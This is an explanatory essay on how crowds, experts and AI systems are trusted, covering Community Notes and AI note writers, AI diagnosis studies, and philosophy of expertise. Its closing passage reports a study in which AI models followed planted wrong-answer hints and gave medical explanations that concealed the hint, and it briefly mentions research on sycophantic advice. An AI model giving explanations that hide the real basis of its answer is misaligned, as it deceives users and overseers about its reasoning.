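*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares those 50,000 notes with the 49 million items that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, so he has a stake in the comparison. It's less damning for notes than it looks, because when fact-checkers rate a claim, software finds and labels all the matching posts. A community note covers a single post, so volunteers have to start again with each copy. The 49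 million labels therefore reflect good matching software as well as professional effort, and a platform could use similar software to spread notes. Meta also chose to reduce the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated "false", but it doesn't do this for posts with notes.

Meta says it labels twice as many US posts a day with notes as it did with fact-checks. But volunteers choose different posts. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without one included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. AFP's choices aren't a perfect measure of what needs correcting, but most people would want somebody to check claims like these.

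The same pattern appeared before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes from the preceding month. About a quarter concerned American politics, and many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. But some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had barred its professional fact-checkers from flagging under the old programme.

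In September 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checking. The board has no reason to favour fact-checkers, but it had also complained that Meta hadn't released enough data for outsiders to judge how well notes were working.

### What fact-checkers can't do alone

Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers, who admitted to struggling with the amount of false information. Some used community notes to see which rumours were spreading. One called the system "a good idea that has been badly implemented." Most wanted volunteers to handle simple, low-stakes claims and professionals to investigate the difficult ones. This division of work would also protect their jobs, but it fits the evidence on which notes cite fact-checkers.

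Fact-checkers also struggle to win trust. Chuai and colleagues cite research showing that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates Republicans' statements as false about three times as often as Democrats'. Researchers haven't settled whether this reflects biased selection or a real difference in what politicians say. Volunteers who contribute to Community Notes also flag Republicans' posts more often. But a note on a Republican's post appears only if people who usually side with Republicans find it helpful, whereas a fact-checker's verdict needs no such approval. People also trust notes more than bare warning labels, largely because notes explain what is wrong. Fact-checkers' articles do too, but few users click through to them.

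Because notes require agreement, people who dislike an accurate note can block it by refusing to rate it helpful, and they are most likely to do so on the subjects where corrections matter most. If a platform relied on notes alone, each side could block some corrections to its own falsehoods.

### AI note writers

X has allowed AI systems to write Community Notes since 2025, but only people rate them. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, or 7.4% of the total.

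| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed publicly | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated helpful, among notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used for each note displayed | 304 | 908 |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

The AI notes did better on every main topic, including politics, where X displayed 15.8% of them, compared with 5.7% of the human notes. Raters were also less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or speculative. This makes sense under X's rule, because people on the other side have little to object to in a calm note with many links.

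Some of the gap comes from an uneven comparison. X lets AI accounts write notes only on posts they consider misleading, while about 18% of human notes say that a post is not misleading, and raters may see less reason to display those. The study also measures whether raters liked the notes, which is related to accuracy but not the same, so a fluent note with a subtle mistake could be rated well.

The AI writers' most common fault was correcting things that didn't need it. Raters gave this as a reason in half of their unhelpful ratings of the AI notes. In one note, an AI writer correctly identified where a character in a meme came from but missed the joke. In another, the AI writer pointed out that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had said there. Knowing which claims are worth checking is a large part of a fact-checker's job, and the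 AI writers were worse at it than volunteers.

They also relied on the same professionals, with Reuters, the BBC, AP and fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact among their most frequent sources. AI has therefore made it easier to turn existing reporting into notes, without reducing the need for original reporting.

By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all the notes visible on X, according to figures that Mündges cites from the news site Indicator. The volunteers' main contribution is shifting from writing notes to judging them. X hasn't said who runs the AI accounts or which models they use. If several depend on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and human raters who agree across party lines won't necessarily catch them. The number of human notes held steady during R Street's study. But people whose first note appears are far more likely to write another,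 so if AI notes take up most of the raters' attention, fewer newcomers may get that encouragement.

### Galaxy Zoo

Astronomers found a different way to divide the work. By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed almost 900,000 galaxies with a telescope in New Mexico. Researchers wanted to know which were spirals and which were smooth ovals, called ellipticals, but software wasn't good at telling them apart. Kevin Schawinski, a graduate student at Oxford, had sorted 50,000 by eye in a week and didn't want to do the rest.

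Astronomers put images of galaxies on a website called Galaxy Zoo, with a short tutorial and a few buttons. Volunteers made more than 50 million classifications in the first year, so dozens of people looked at each galaxy. Their combined answers agreed closely with those of professional astronomers on galaxies both had classified. The volunteers didn't need to understand how galaxies form, because the astronomers had picked a question that anyone with good eyesight could answer. The astronomers could also check a sample of the answers themselves.

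The astronomers also had to catch an error shared by the volunteers, who reported more spirals turning anticlockwise than clockwise, although the two should be about equally common. To test this, the team showed them mirror images of some of the galaxies. A real difference would have reversed in the mirror images, but volunteers still chose anticlockwise more often, so the difference came from their own bias.

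Volunteers sometimes noticed things that the project's design had left out. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, saw a blue-green smudge near one galaxy and asked about it on the project's forum, because none of the buttons fitted it. Astronomers observed it with larger telescopes and concluded that a quasar, an extremely bright region around a black hole, had lit up a huge cloud of gas and had since faded.

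## Can AI replace a doctor's judgement, and can patients use it alone?

Unlike the astronomers behind Galaxy Zoo, doctors can seldom reduce their problem to one simple question. Someone has to decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order, what the results mean and what to do next. Researchers have tested AI on all these tasks, and have compared AI alone, doctors alone, doctors with AI and patients with AI. AI alone now often beats doctors on written cases, but people who use it benefit much less than those results suggest.

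### Puzzles from a medical journal

In October 2026, the journal *Science* published Microsoft's comparison of its own AI system with general physicians. The researchers used more than 300 highly unusual cases and let the doctors consult textbooks and the internet (Lapid, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). The system scored 83% and the doctors scored 36% (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026).

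An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since 2017 into question-and-answer games. The player, a doctor or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped. The player can then ask about her history, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

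A language model with the full case file answers the player's questions, but reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never did, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help. Another model compares the player's final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if both would lead to largely the same treatment. Physicians who checked 508 of the first model's answers flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

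Microsoft's system has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, one argues against the favourite, one objects to expensive tests of little value and one checks the panel's work for consistency. The 2025 results show what the panel added to o3, an OpenAI model:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
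|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel using o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Panel using o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

At its cheaper setting, the panel was barely more accurate than o3 alone but spent about 70% less. This supports the view in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) that most of the accuracy comes from the underlying models. The panel helped other models more, raising accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across several companies' models.

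In the 2025 version, as Medical Economics noted, the doctors had to work without textbooks, colleagues or AI. That could explain their low score, but the explanation is much weaker after the *Science* study, in which doctors with reference materials still got fewer than half as many cases right as the system did. However, they were generalists working alone. A hospital would send most of these patients to specialists, who would discuss them with each other, and neither version tested that.

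The journal's cases also include hardly any patients who needed only rest and reassurance, so a test built from them can't measure how often a system wrongly flags serious illness. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about a sore throat and two of them have cancer. A system that catches both, but also flags 5% of the others as possible cancer cases, would send about 50 people for scans and biopsies they don't need.

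Unnecessary tests are a concern. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) describes 200 cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Microsoft's system cost less than doctors in the 2025 test because its designers had told it to watch the budget, but o3 alone cost 2.6 times as much as the doctors.

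AI has a smaller lead on real emergency patients. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The patients were randomly selected from one hospital's emergency room, so this is better evidence about ordinary practice than a set of famous puzzles. But the model worked from medical profiles and histories that someone else had collected. The study's abstract, quoted by MedicalBrief, calls for prospective trials, which follow new patients from the start instead of looking back at old records.

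### Everyday complaints

Most people who see a doctor have much more common illnesses than those in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) compared eight doctors in Poland with an AI system called Doctorina and four general-purpose models. Five of the doctors were specialists in family or internal medicine and three were still training. The doctors and AI systems questioned simulated patients in 150 invented primary-care cases, then gave a diagnosis, a plan for tests and a first treatment.

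| | Main diagnosis correct | Score for tests (0–100) | Score for treatment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Six of the nine authors list an affiliation with A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, a company in Cyprus, so this looks like a developer testing its own product. That is a reason to be cautious about Doctorina's lead over the other models, which was small over Kimi K3. It matters less for the comparison with doctors, because four models from unconnected companies also outscored the doctors. The invented cases are a bigger weakness. Nkansah and colleagues cite an earlier study of real patients' data in which general-purpose models did worse than physicians and fell further behind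 when they had to gather the information step by step.

The AI systems also tended to make the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed the same diagnosis in about one in 1,000 cases. They actually did so in eight of the 150 cases. In seven of those eight, every doctor who saw the case missed it too, so some of these cases were probably very hard or had a debatable official answer. In 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong, at least one other model was right. A second AI opinion can help, but only if someone can tell which opinion to believe.

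A correct diagnosis did not guarantee a good plan. In 23 cases Doctorina named the right illness but reviewers rated its tests or treatment below "good", and in 14 it named the wrong illness but still proposed good tests and treatment. A wrong diagnosis can still lead to a good plan because several illnesses can require the same first steps. With most viral sore throats, for example, it makes no difference to the patient which virus is responsible.

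Doctors' organisations have objected to how people describe results like these. A day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, the American Medical Association and five specialty societies said that describing AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). These groups have their members' standing to protect, and the evidence from written cases is now mostly against them. But a written case leaves out the physical examination and, usually, the work of getting a clear story from a frightened or confused person.

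### Patients with a chatbot

Getting a clear story was a large part of the problem when members of the public used chatbots themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they had fallen ill at home, in a randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

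Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control, used an internet search or their own knowledge. For each scenario, participants had to choose what to do and name the conditions behind that choice. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

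When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, so if 34% of the model users named one, about 48% of the control group did.

Choosing what to do was harder for everyone. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, and people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. When people were wrong, they tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

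The transcripts show where the information went missing:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to participants | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participants' final answers | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations between users and AI models and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down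 in a dark room.

Even more was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most half as many participants named one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Laypeople may also find a wrong answer as convincing as a right one.

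The participants weren't really ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. Someone with a terrible headache can answer questions about it that a page of notes doesn't cover, but may also be too frightened or in too much pain to type a careful description. The models date from 2024 and are far behind today's, so the exact percentages are out of date. A better model could ask for missing symptoms and give more consistent advice, but users could still choose the wrong item from a list, even if the model were perfect.

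Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients got better results than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones. Microsoft's test and the Doctorina study both relied on simulated patients, who answer every question clearly. The scores from these two studies are good evidence of how well an AI system does when patients answer clearly, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do with real patients.

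### When the AI asks the questions

Doctors ask about symptoms that patients don't think to mention, and newer AI systems can too. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SymptomAI* with 13,917 users of Fitbit, Google's health-tracking app, who described real symptoms to an AI system Google had built on its Gemini models. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. In the basic version, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. In two versions, the AI system worked from the standard questions medical students learn, such as when the symptom started, where it is and what makes it worse. In the other two, it chose its own questions.

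Versions that interviewed the user were on average 28% more accurate than the basic one. A version was counted as accurate in a case if its list of up to five possible diagnoses included the one the user later reported getting from a health care provider. The version with standard questions was accurate in 77.5% of cases and the version that wrote its own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients may therefore benefit more from being asked sensible questions than from using an AI that can write its own.

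The system also did better than doctors who read the same conversations. For 517 users, two clinicians each listed possible diagnoses, and another clinician ranked their lists and the AI's without knowing who had written each. The AI's list came first more than half the time, compared with the third of the time expected by chance. But the clinicians couldn't examine the patients or ask their own questions, so the result doesn't show whether the AI would do better than a doctor in an actual visit.

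Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported a diagnosis from a provider, and nobody knows how accurate the AI was for the rest, many of whom may never have seen a doctor. More importantly, Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list, not what users concluded from it. Their study shows that an interview can recover much of the information that Bean's participants left out, but not that users can act sensibly on the answer. A person who reads that a headache might be a migraine, tension, a sinus infection, dehydration or a bleed in the brain still has to decide whether to go to bed or call an ambulance.

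One solution is to let AI interview the patient and leave the decision to a doctor. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 patients who had urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with a Google system called AMIE up to five days before the visit, and the doctor or nurse practitioner received the conversation and a summary. A separate physician watched every chat live and could stop it, but never had to. This physician corrected any of AMIE's errors afterwards.

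AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', and its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate. But they rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had met the patients and worked in that clinic, so they probably knew which tests were easy to arrange and which could wait.

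The clinicians could read AMIE's list before making their own, so the study doesn't cleanly compare AI with doctors. It had no group of patients who went without AIME, so it can't show whether the interviews improved anyone's care. It also left out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, and every patient needed a computer and good English. Within those limits, it's encouraging that real patients could give AMIE enough information to work with. They also didn't have to interpret its answer alone.

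### Doctors with AI

*Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 65% of physicians used AI daily or weekly, though this includes administrative work such as writing notes. Experiments often find that a doctor working with a good AI system does worse than one of the two would alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists did no better at reading chest X-rays with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only slightly. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

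A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a doctor and an AI system judge 100 cases, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 50 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 30 | 10 |

The AI alone gets 80 right and the doctor alone gets 60. If the doctor could always tell who was right, together they would get 90. If the doctor follows the AI in a random half of the 40 cases where only one of them is right, they get 70, which is worse than the AI alone. The doctor can improve on the AI's answers only by recognising the 10 cases that the AI gets wrong and the doctor gets right. Meehl saw the same difficulty in letting clinicians overrule a formula.

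In the 2026 ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues asked 82 physicians at seven hospitals to diagnose difficult rheumatology cases, which involve diseases of the joints and immune system. The physicians first gave their own diagnosis. Half then used conventional search tools, and half used Prof. Valmed, a certified AI system for supporting diagnosis. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results:

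| | AI group | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before using the tool | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct after using the tool | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Doctors using the tool reached the same accuracy in less than half the time, so they could see more patients or spend longer with each one. Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool merely speeds up confident mistakes is therefore too harsh. It would also be wrong to advertise the tool as a safeguard against misdiagnosis, because both groups still missed about two-thirds of the diagnoses, and the researchers reported overconfidence and too much reliance on the AI. Doctors who rely on such tools for years may also lose some of their own skill.

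AI may help more when it checks a clinician's work than when it answers a question. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, a tool built on an OpenAI model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, where red marks a possible serious mistake. The clinician doesn't have to think to ask for help and still makes the final decision. Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics in 2025. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those without it.

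The effect on patients was much less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tool may still have helped. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic get better even after a mistake, so a large fall in errors may produce only a small change in health. A study would need follow-up reports from roughly 25,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 4.3% to 3.8%.

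The reviewers also judged errors from written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better without changing it much. Whether patients benefit is therefore a separate question from whether clinicians make fewer errors. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) covered a newer study of the Nairobi tool in July 2026.

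### Prescribing without a visit in Utah

Utah has begun to let AI make some decisions that used to require a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a state-approved pilot lets Nolla Health's system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, but a new prescription requires a fresh judgement because a clinician hasn't already chosen the treatment.

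Doctors' oversight of the acne system loosens as it treats more patients:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101–500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a sample every week |

The plan resembles how hospitals train young doctors, who earn more independence as their supervisors see more of their work. It also gives the state evidence that simulated patients can't provide, because the system has to deal with real people who describe their skin badly or forget to mention an allergy. Acne is a sensible place to start because a poor choice of cream is usually easy to notice and reverse.

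A record of this length can rule out only fairly common mistakes. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. An error that harms one patient in 2,000 would have a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but it wouldn't be for a heart medicine or a blood thinner. A state extending the scheme to such drugs would need to keep doctors checking prescriptions for thousands of patients.

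Relying on the count also means assuming that the system and the reviewers stay the same. If the company replaces the underlying model after 500 patients, much of the record comes from a system that no longer makes the decisions. A physician who has approved 99 sensible prescriptions in a row may check the next one less carefully. The state could test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue and counting how many the physicians catch.

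## How can a non-expert tell whom or what to trust?

Utah can ask physicians to check an AI system's prescriptions, but most people who need advice can't arrange such a check. If the woman with the sore throat keeps getting infections, one specialist may tell her to have her tonsils out and another to wait. She would have to choose between them without medical knowledge.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, called a layperson's choice between two experts the novice/2-expert problem. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman replied that a novice can sometimes have good reasons to think one expert's grounds are better than the other's, even if she can't assess those grounds herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and past record.

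### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The woman can't check what a specialist tells her about scarring or the immune system, but Goldman thought she could watch how specialists argue with each other. If one answers every objection and the other never answers back, the most likely explanation may be that the first knows more. Levy objects that a well-prepared debater will seem more convincing than a real expert who debates badly. On a forum, she can at least see strangers challenge one another's advice. This test is almost useless with a chatbot, which can produce a fluent reply to any objection whether or not its first answer was right.

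Goldman's best-known argument concerns agreement. Suppose a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes. Their support adds nothing to his word, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong. In symbols, let X mean that one expert accepts a claim H, and Y that a second expert accepts it too. Together they support H with a strength of

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

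The first fraction is the weight of the first expert's opinion, and the second fraction is what the second expert adds. If the second expert always copies the first, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the total stays the same. The total also stays the same if he copies only 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to copy whether the first expert is right or wrong.

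Suppose that "operate" and "wait" start out equally likely to be right, and that each specialist is right 80% of the time. If one specialist recommends an option, it is 80% likely to be right. A second specialist who examines the patient separately and agrees raises this to 94%, while one who repeats the first specialist's letter leaves it at 80%. If a colleague who would have caught some mistakes reads the letter critically and agrees, the probability is between 80% and 94%.

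Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. If a nurse who has worked with twenty surgeons always repeats what one of them says, her choice of him is still some evidence that he is good.

Levy worries that outsiders can't judge whether experts reached their views independently, because even good scientists rely on one another. When critics dismiss the consensus on climate change as groupthink, only someone who knows the field well can tell whether climate scientists rely on each other too much. Crowds and AI systems raise the same problem, since forum members may have read the same article and chatbots may share mistakes.

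Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because an examining board vouches that a candidate has mastered what its members consider essential. Forum members seldom have credentials that a reader can verify. AI systems have exam results and sometimes a regulator's approval, but these apply to a particular version doing a particular job.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap, but a patient who knows nothing about cancer can still take the funding into account. She would find it much harder to notice a bias that a whole profession shares.

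A chatbot's developer wants users to come back, which may favour agreeable answers. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined this bias with 30 decision tasks. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% expected sycophantic advice to push people's decisions further apart. In the experiment, the conversations brought decisions closer together, so flattering advice doesn't always harden people's initial opinions.

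Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best evidence for trusting them. He argued that outsiders can often judge that record without being experts themselves, because they can check a claim later even if only an expert could have made it at the time. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A driver who can't diagnose an engine can tell whether it starts after the repair. Trust can then spread, because experts who have proved themselves train others and vouch for them.

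Such records are often hard to get for human experts. A juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right, and the woman probably can't find out how each specialist's earlier patients fared. Prediction markets publish their records, and testers can put thousands of questions to an AI system in a short time, so the record of a crowd or a machine can be easier to check than a human expert's.

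Levy accepts that all five are real evidence, but he objects that people can use them only to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts a climate sceptic will count other sceptics as the experts who agree. His objection is persuasive for bitter disputes, in which each side rejects the other's authorities, but less so for the car, because whether it starts doesn't depend on what its owner believes.

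### Fields with a test that outsiders can see

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen calls a field obvious if it produces results that an ordinary adult can judge, and subtle if it doesn't. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Few passengers understand aeronautical engineering, but they know that planes rarely crash, which gives them a reason to trust the field and the licences it awards. But Nguyen can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage, although proof-checking software now lets outsiders check some proofs.

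Laypeople can sometimes trust a field they can't test because a field they can test depends on it. They can't check particle physics directly, for example, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field that laypeople can't check in either way a cognitive island, and suggests morality and art as likely examples. In such a field, people need some expertise to find an expert. Those with fairly good judgement can find advisers who improve it, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan who wants moral guidance will probably pick someone who makes his views worse, and those views will then guide his next choice. Nguyen stresses that this can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

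A chatbot uses the same confident tone in fields where bad answers are easy to spot, such as cooking, and in fields where they are hard to spot, such as ethics. Someone who has seen its recipes work may start to trust its moral advice as well, though the recipes are no evidence that the advice is good.

### Home repair and vaccines

Nguyen's distinction helps with a puzzle about social media. In *Do It Yourself Content and the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2025) ask why the most popular online teachers of plumbing, baking or the guitar usually know their subject, while people who mislead the public about vaccines also attract huge audiences. One YouTube channel that they say popularised COVID-19 misinformation had 2.88 million subscribers, while the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American medical centre, had 1.01 million.

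They answer that viewers of home-repair videos don't have to identify an expert. A man with a blocked sink watches a video, tries the method and sees whether the water drains. If it does, he is more likely to press "like" or watch another video by the same person. The platform's software combines millions of these reactions and moves good teachers up the list. Whether this works depends on five conditions, which the table applies to two cases.

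| Condition | Blocked sink | Vaccine safety |
|---|---|---|
| Do viewers know what evidence matters? | Yes, whether the water drains | Often not, since it comes from trials and health records |
| Can they judge that evidence? | Yes, by looking | Rarely, without training |
| How soon can they judge it? | Within minutes | Sometimes only after years |
| How finely must they distinguish between experts? | Any competent plumber will do | High stakes call for real specialists |
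| Do they judge independently? | Partly, since many try the method themselves | Less so, if they repeat what they have heard |

A vaccine is especially hard to judge from experience, because a person who stays well after getting it might have stayed well without it.

Amico-Korby and colleagues have no systematic data on the quality of home-repair videos, and invite readers to search YouTube and see for themselves. One rival explanation is political identity, which affects what people believe about vaccines, and they accept that it may belong on their list. Another is that more people have a motive to lie about vaccines than about cakes. Amico-Korby and colleagues reply that deceptive cake recipes are rare partly because bakers would notice. Their account implies that popularity will sometimes mislead people about home repair. An amateur's wiring can work for years before it starts a fire,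 so viewers' satisfaction is much weaker evidence about a wiring video than about one on drains.

Where the crowd fails, one proposal is for platforms to label and promote videos by experts with credentials from public institutions. This would help a viewer who trusts medical schools but can't tell which speakers attended one. A viewer who thinks medical schools are corrupt might use the same label to decide whom to avoid.

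### Doing your own research

People who distrust a claim often look it up. Professional fact-checkers do this too, and many courses on judging online information teach it. Judging a page just by reading it closely works badly even for educated people. Amico-Korby and colleagues describe a study in which only two of ten Stanford historians evaluated websites well, because most stayed on the page and relied on signs such as citations and professional seals.

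Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested whether searching online helps people judge if news is true. In five experiments, Americans rated popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication. The researchers compared these ratings with the most common verdict from six professional fact-checkers. In the first and last experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to search online or not. In the other three, each person rated an article before and after searching. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often people called an article true.

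| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. As 2, but 3–6 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had believed one changed to "false".

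The result is less alarming because searching also tended to raise belief in true articles, as the last column shows, and most news that people read is true. The increases in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance, however. At the rates in the first experiment, someone who looked up 95 true stories and 5 false ones would believe about seven more of the true ones and rarely even one more of the false ones. But people mostly look up stories they already doubt, and more of those are probably false.

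The recorded searches suggest that people went wrong by taking their search terms from the false article itself. When they searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, against 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, and searches for "famine" without that word never did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so a search for it finds mainly sites that repeat the story. This is the same problem as Goldman's guru, because the reader sees several sites agree and can't tell that they copied one another.

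These comparisons don't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs, since people who search carelessly may also read carelessly. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 searches from the last experiment and found that how people searched mattered more than whether they searched at all. Those who rejected a false article had searched more often and used fewer words from its headline. In a further study, Elsweiler and colleagues tried to teach people better search habits through the design of the search page, with limited success.

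### Judging an AI's answers

The wording of a question can mislead a chatbot too. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 100 medical exam questions, then repeated them with a hint that named a wrong answer as correct. Accuracy fell from 92% to 27% for ChatGPT-5, from 86% to 17% for Claude 4.1 Opus and from 89% to 15% for Gemini Pro 2.5. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' almost never did. Users reading the explanations that left out the hint would have seen medical reasons for an answer that came from it. Patients don't write hints like these, but typing "I'm sure it's just a virus" is similar.

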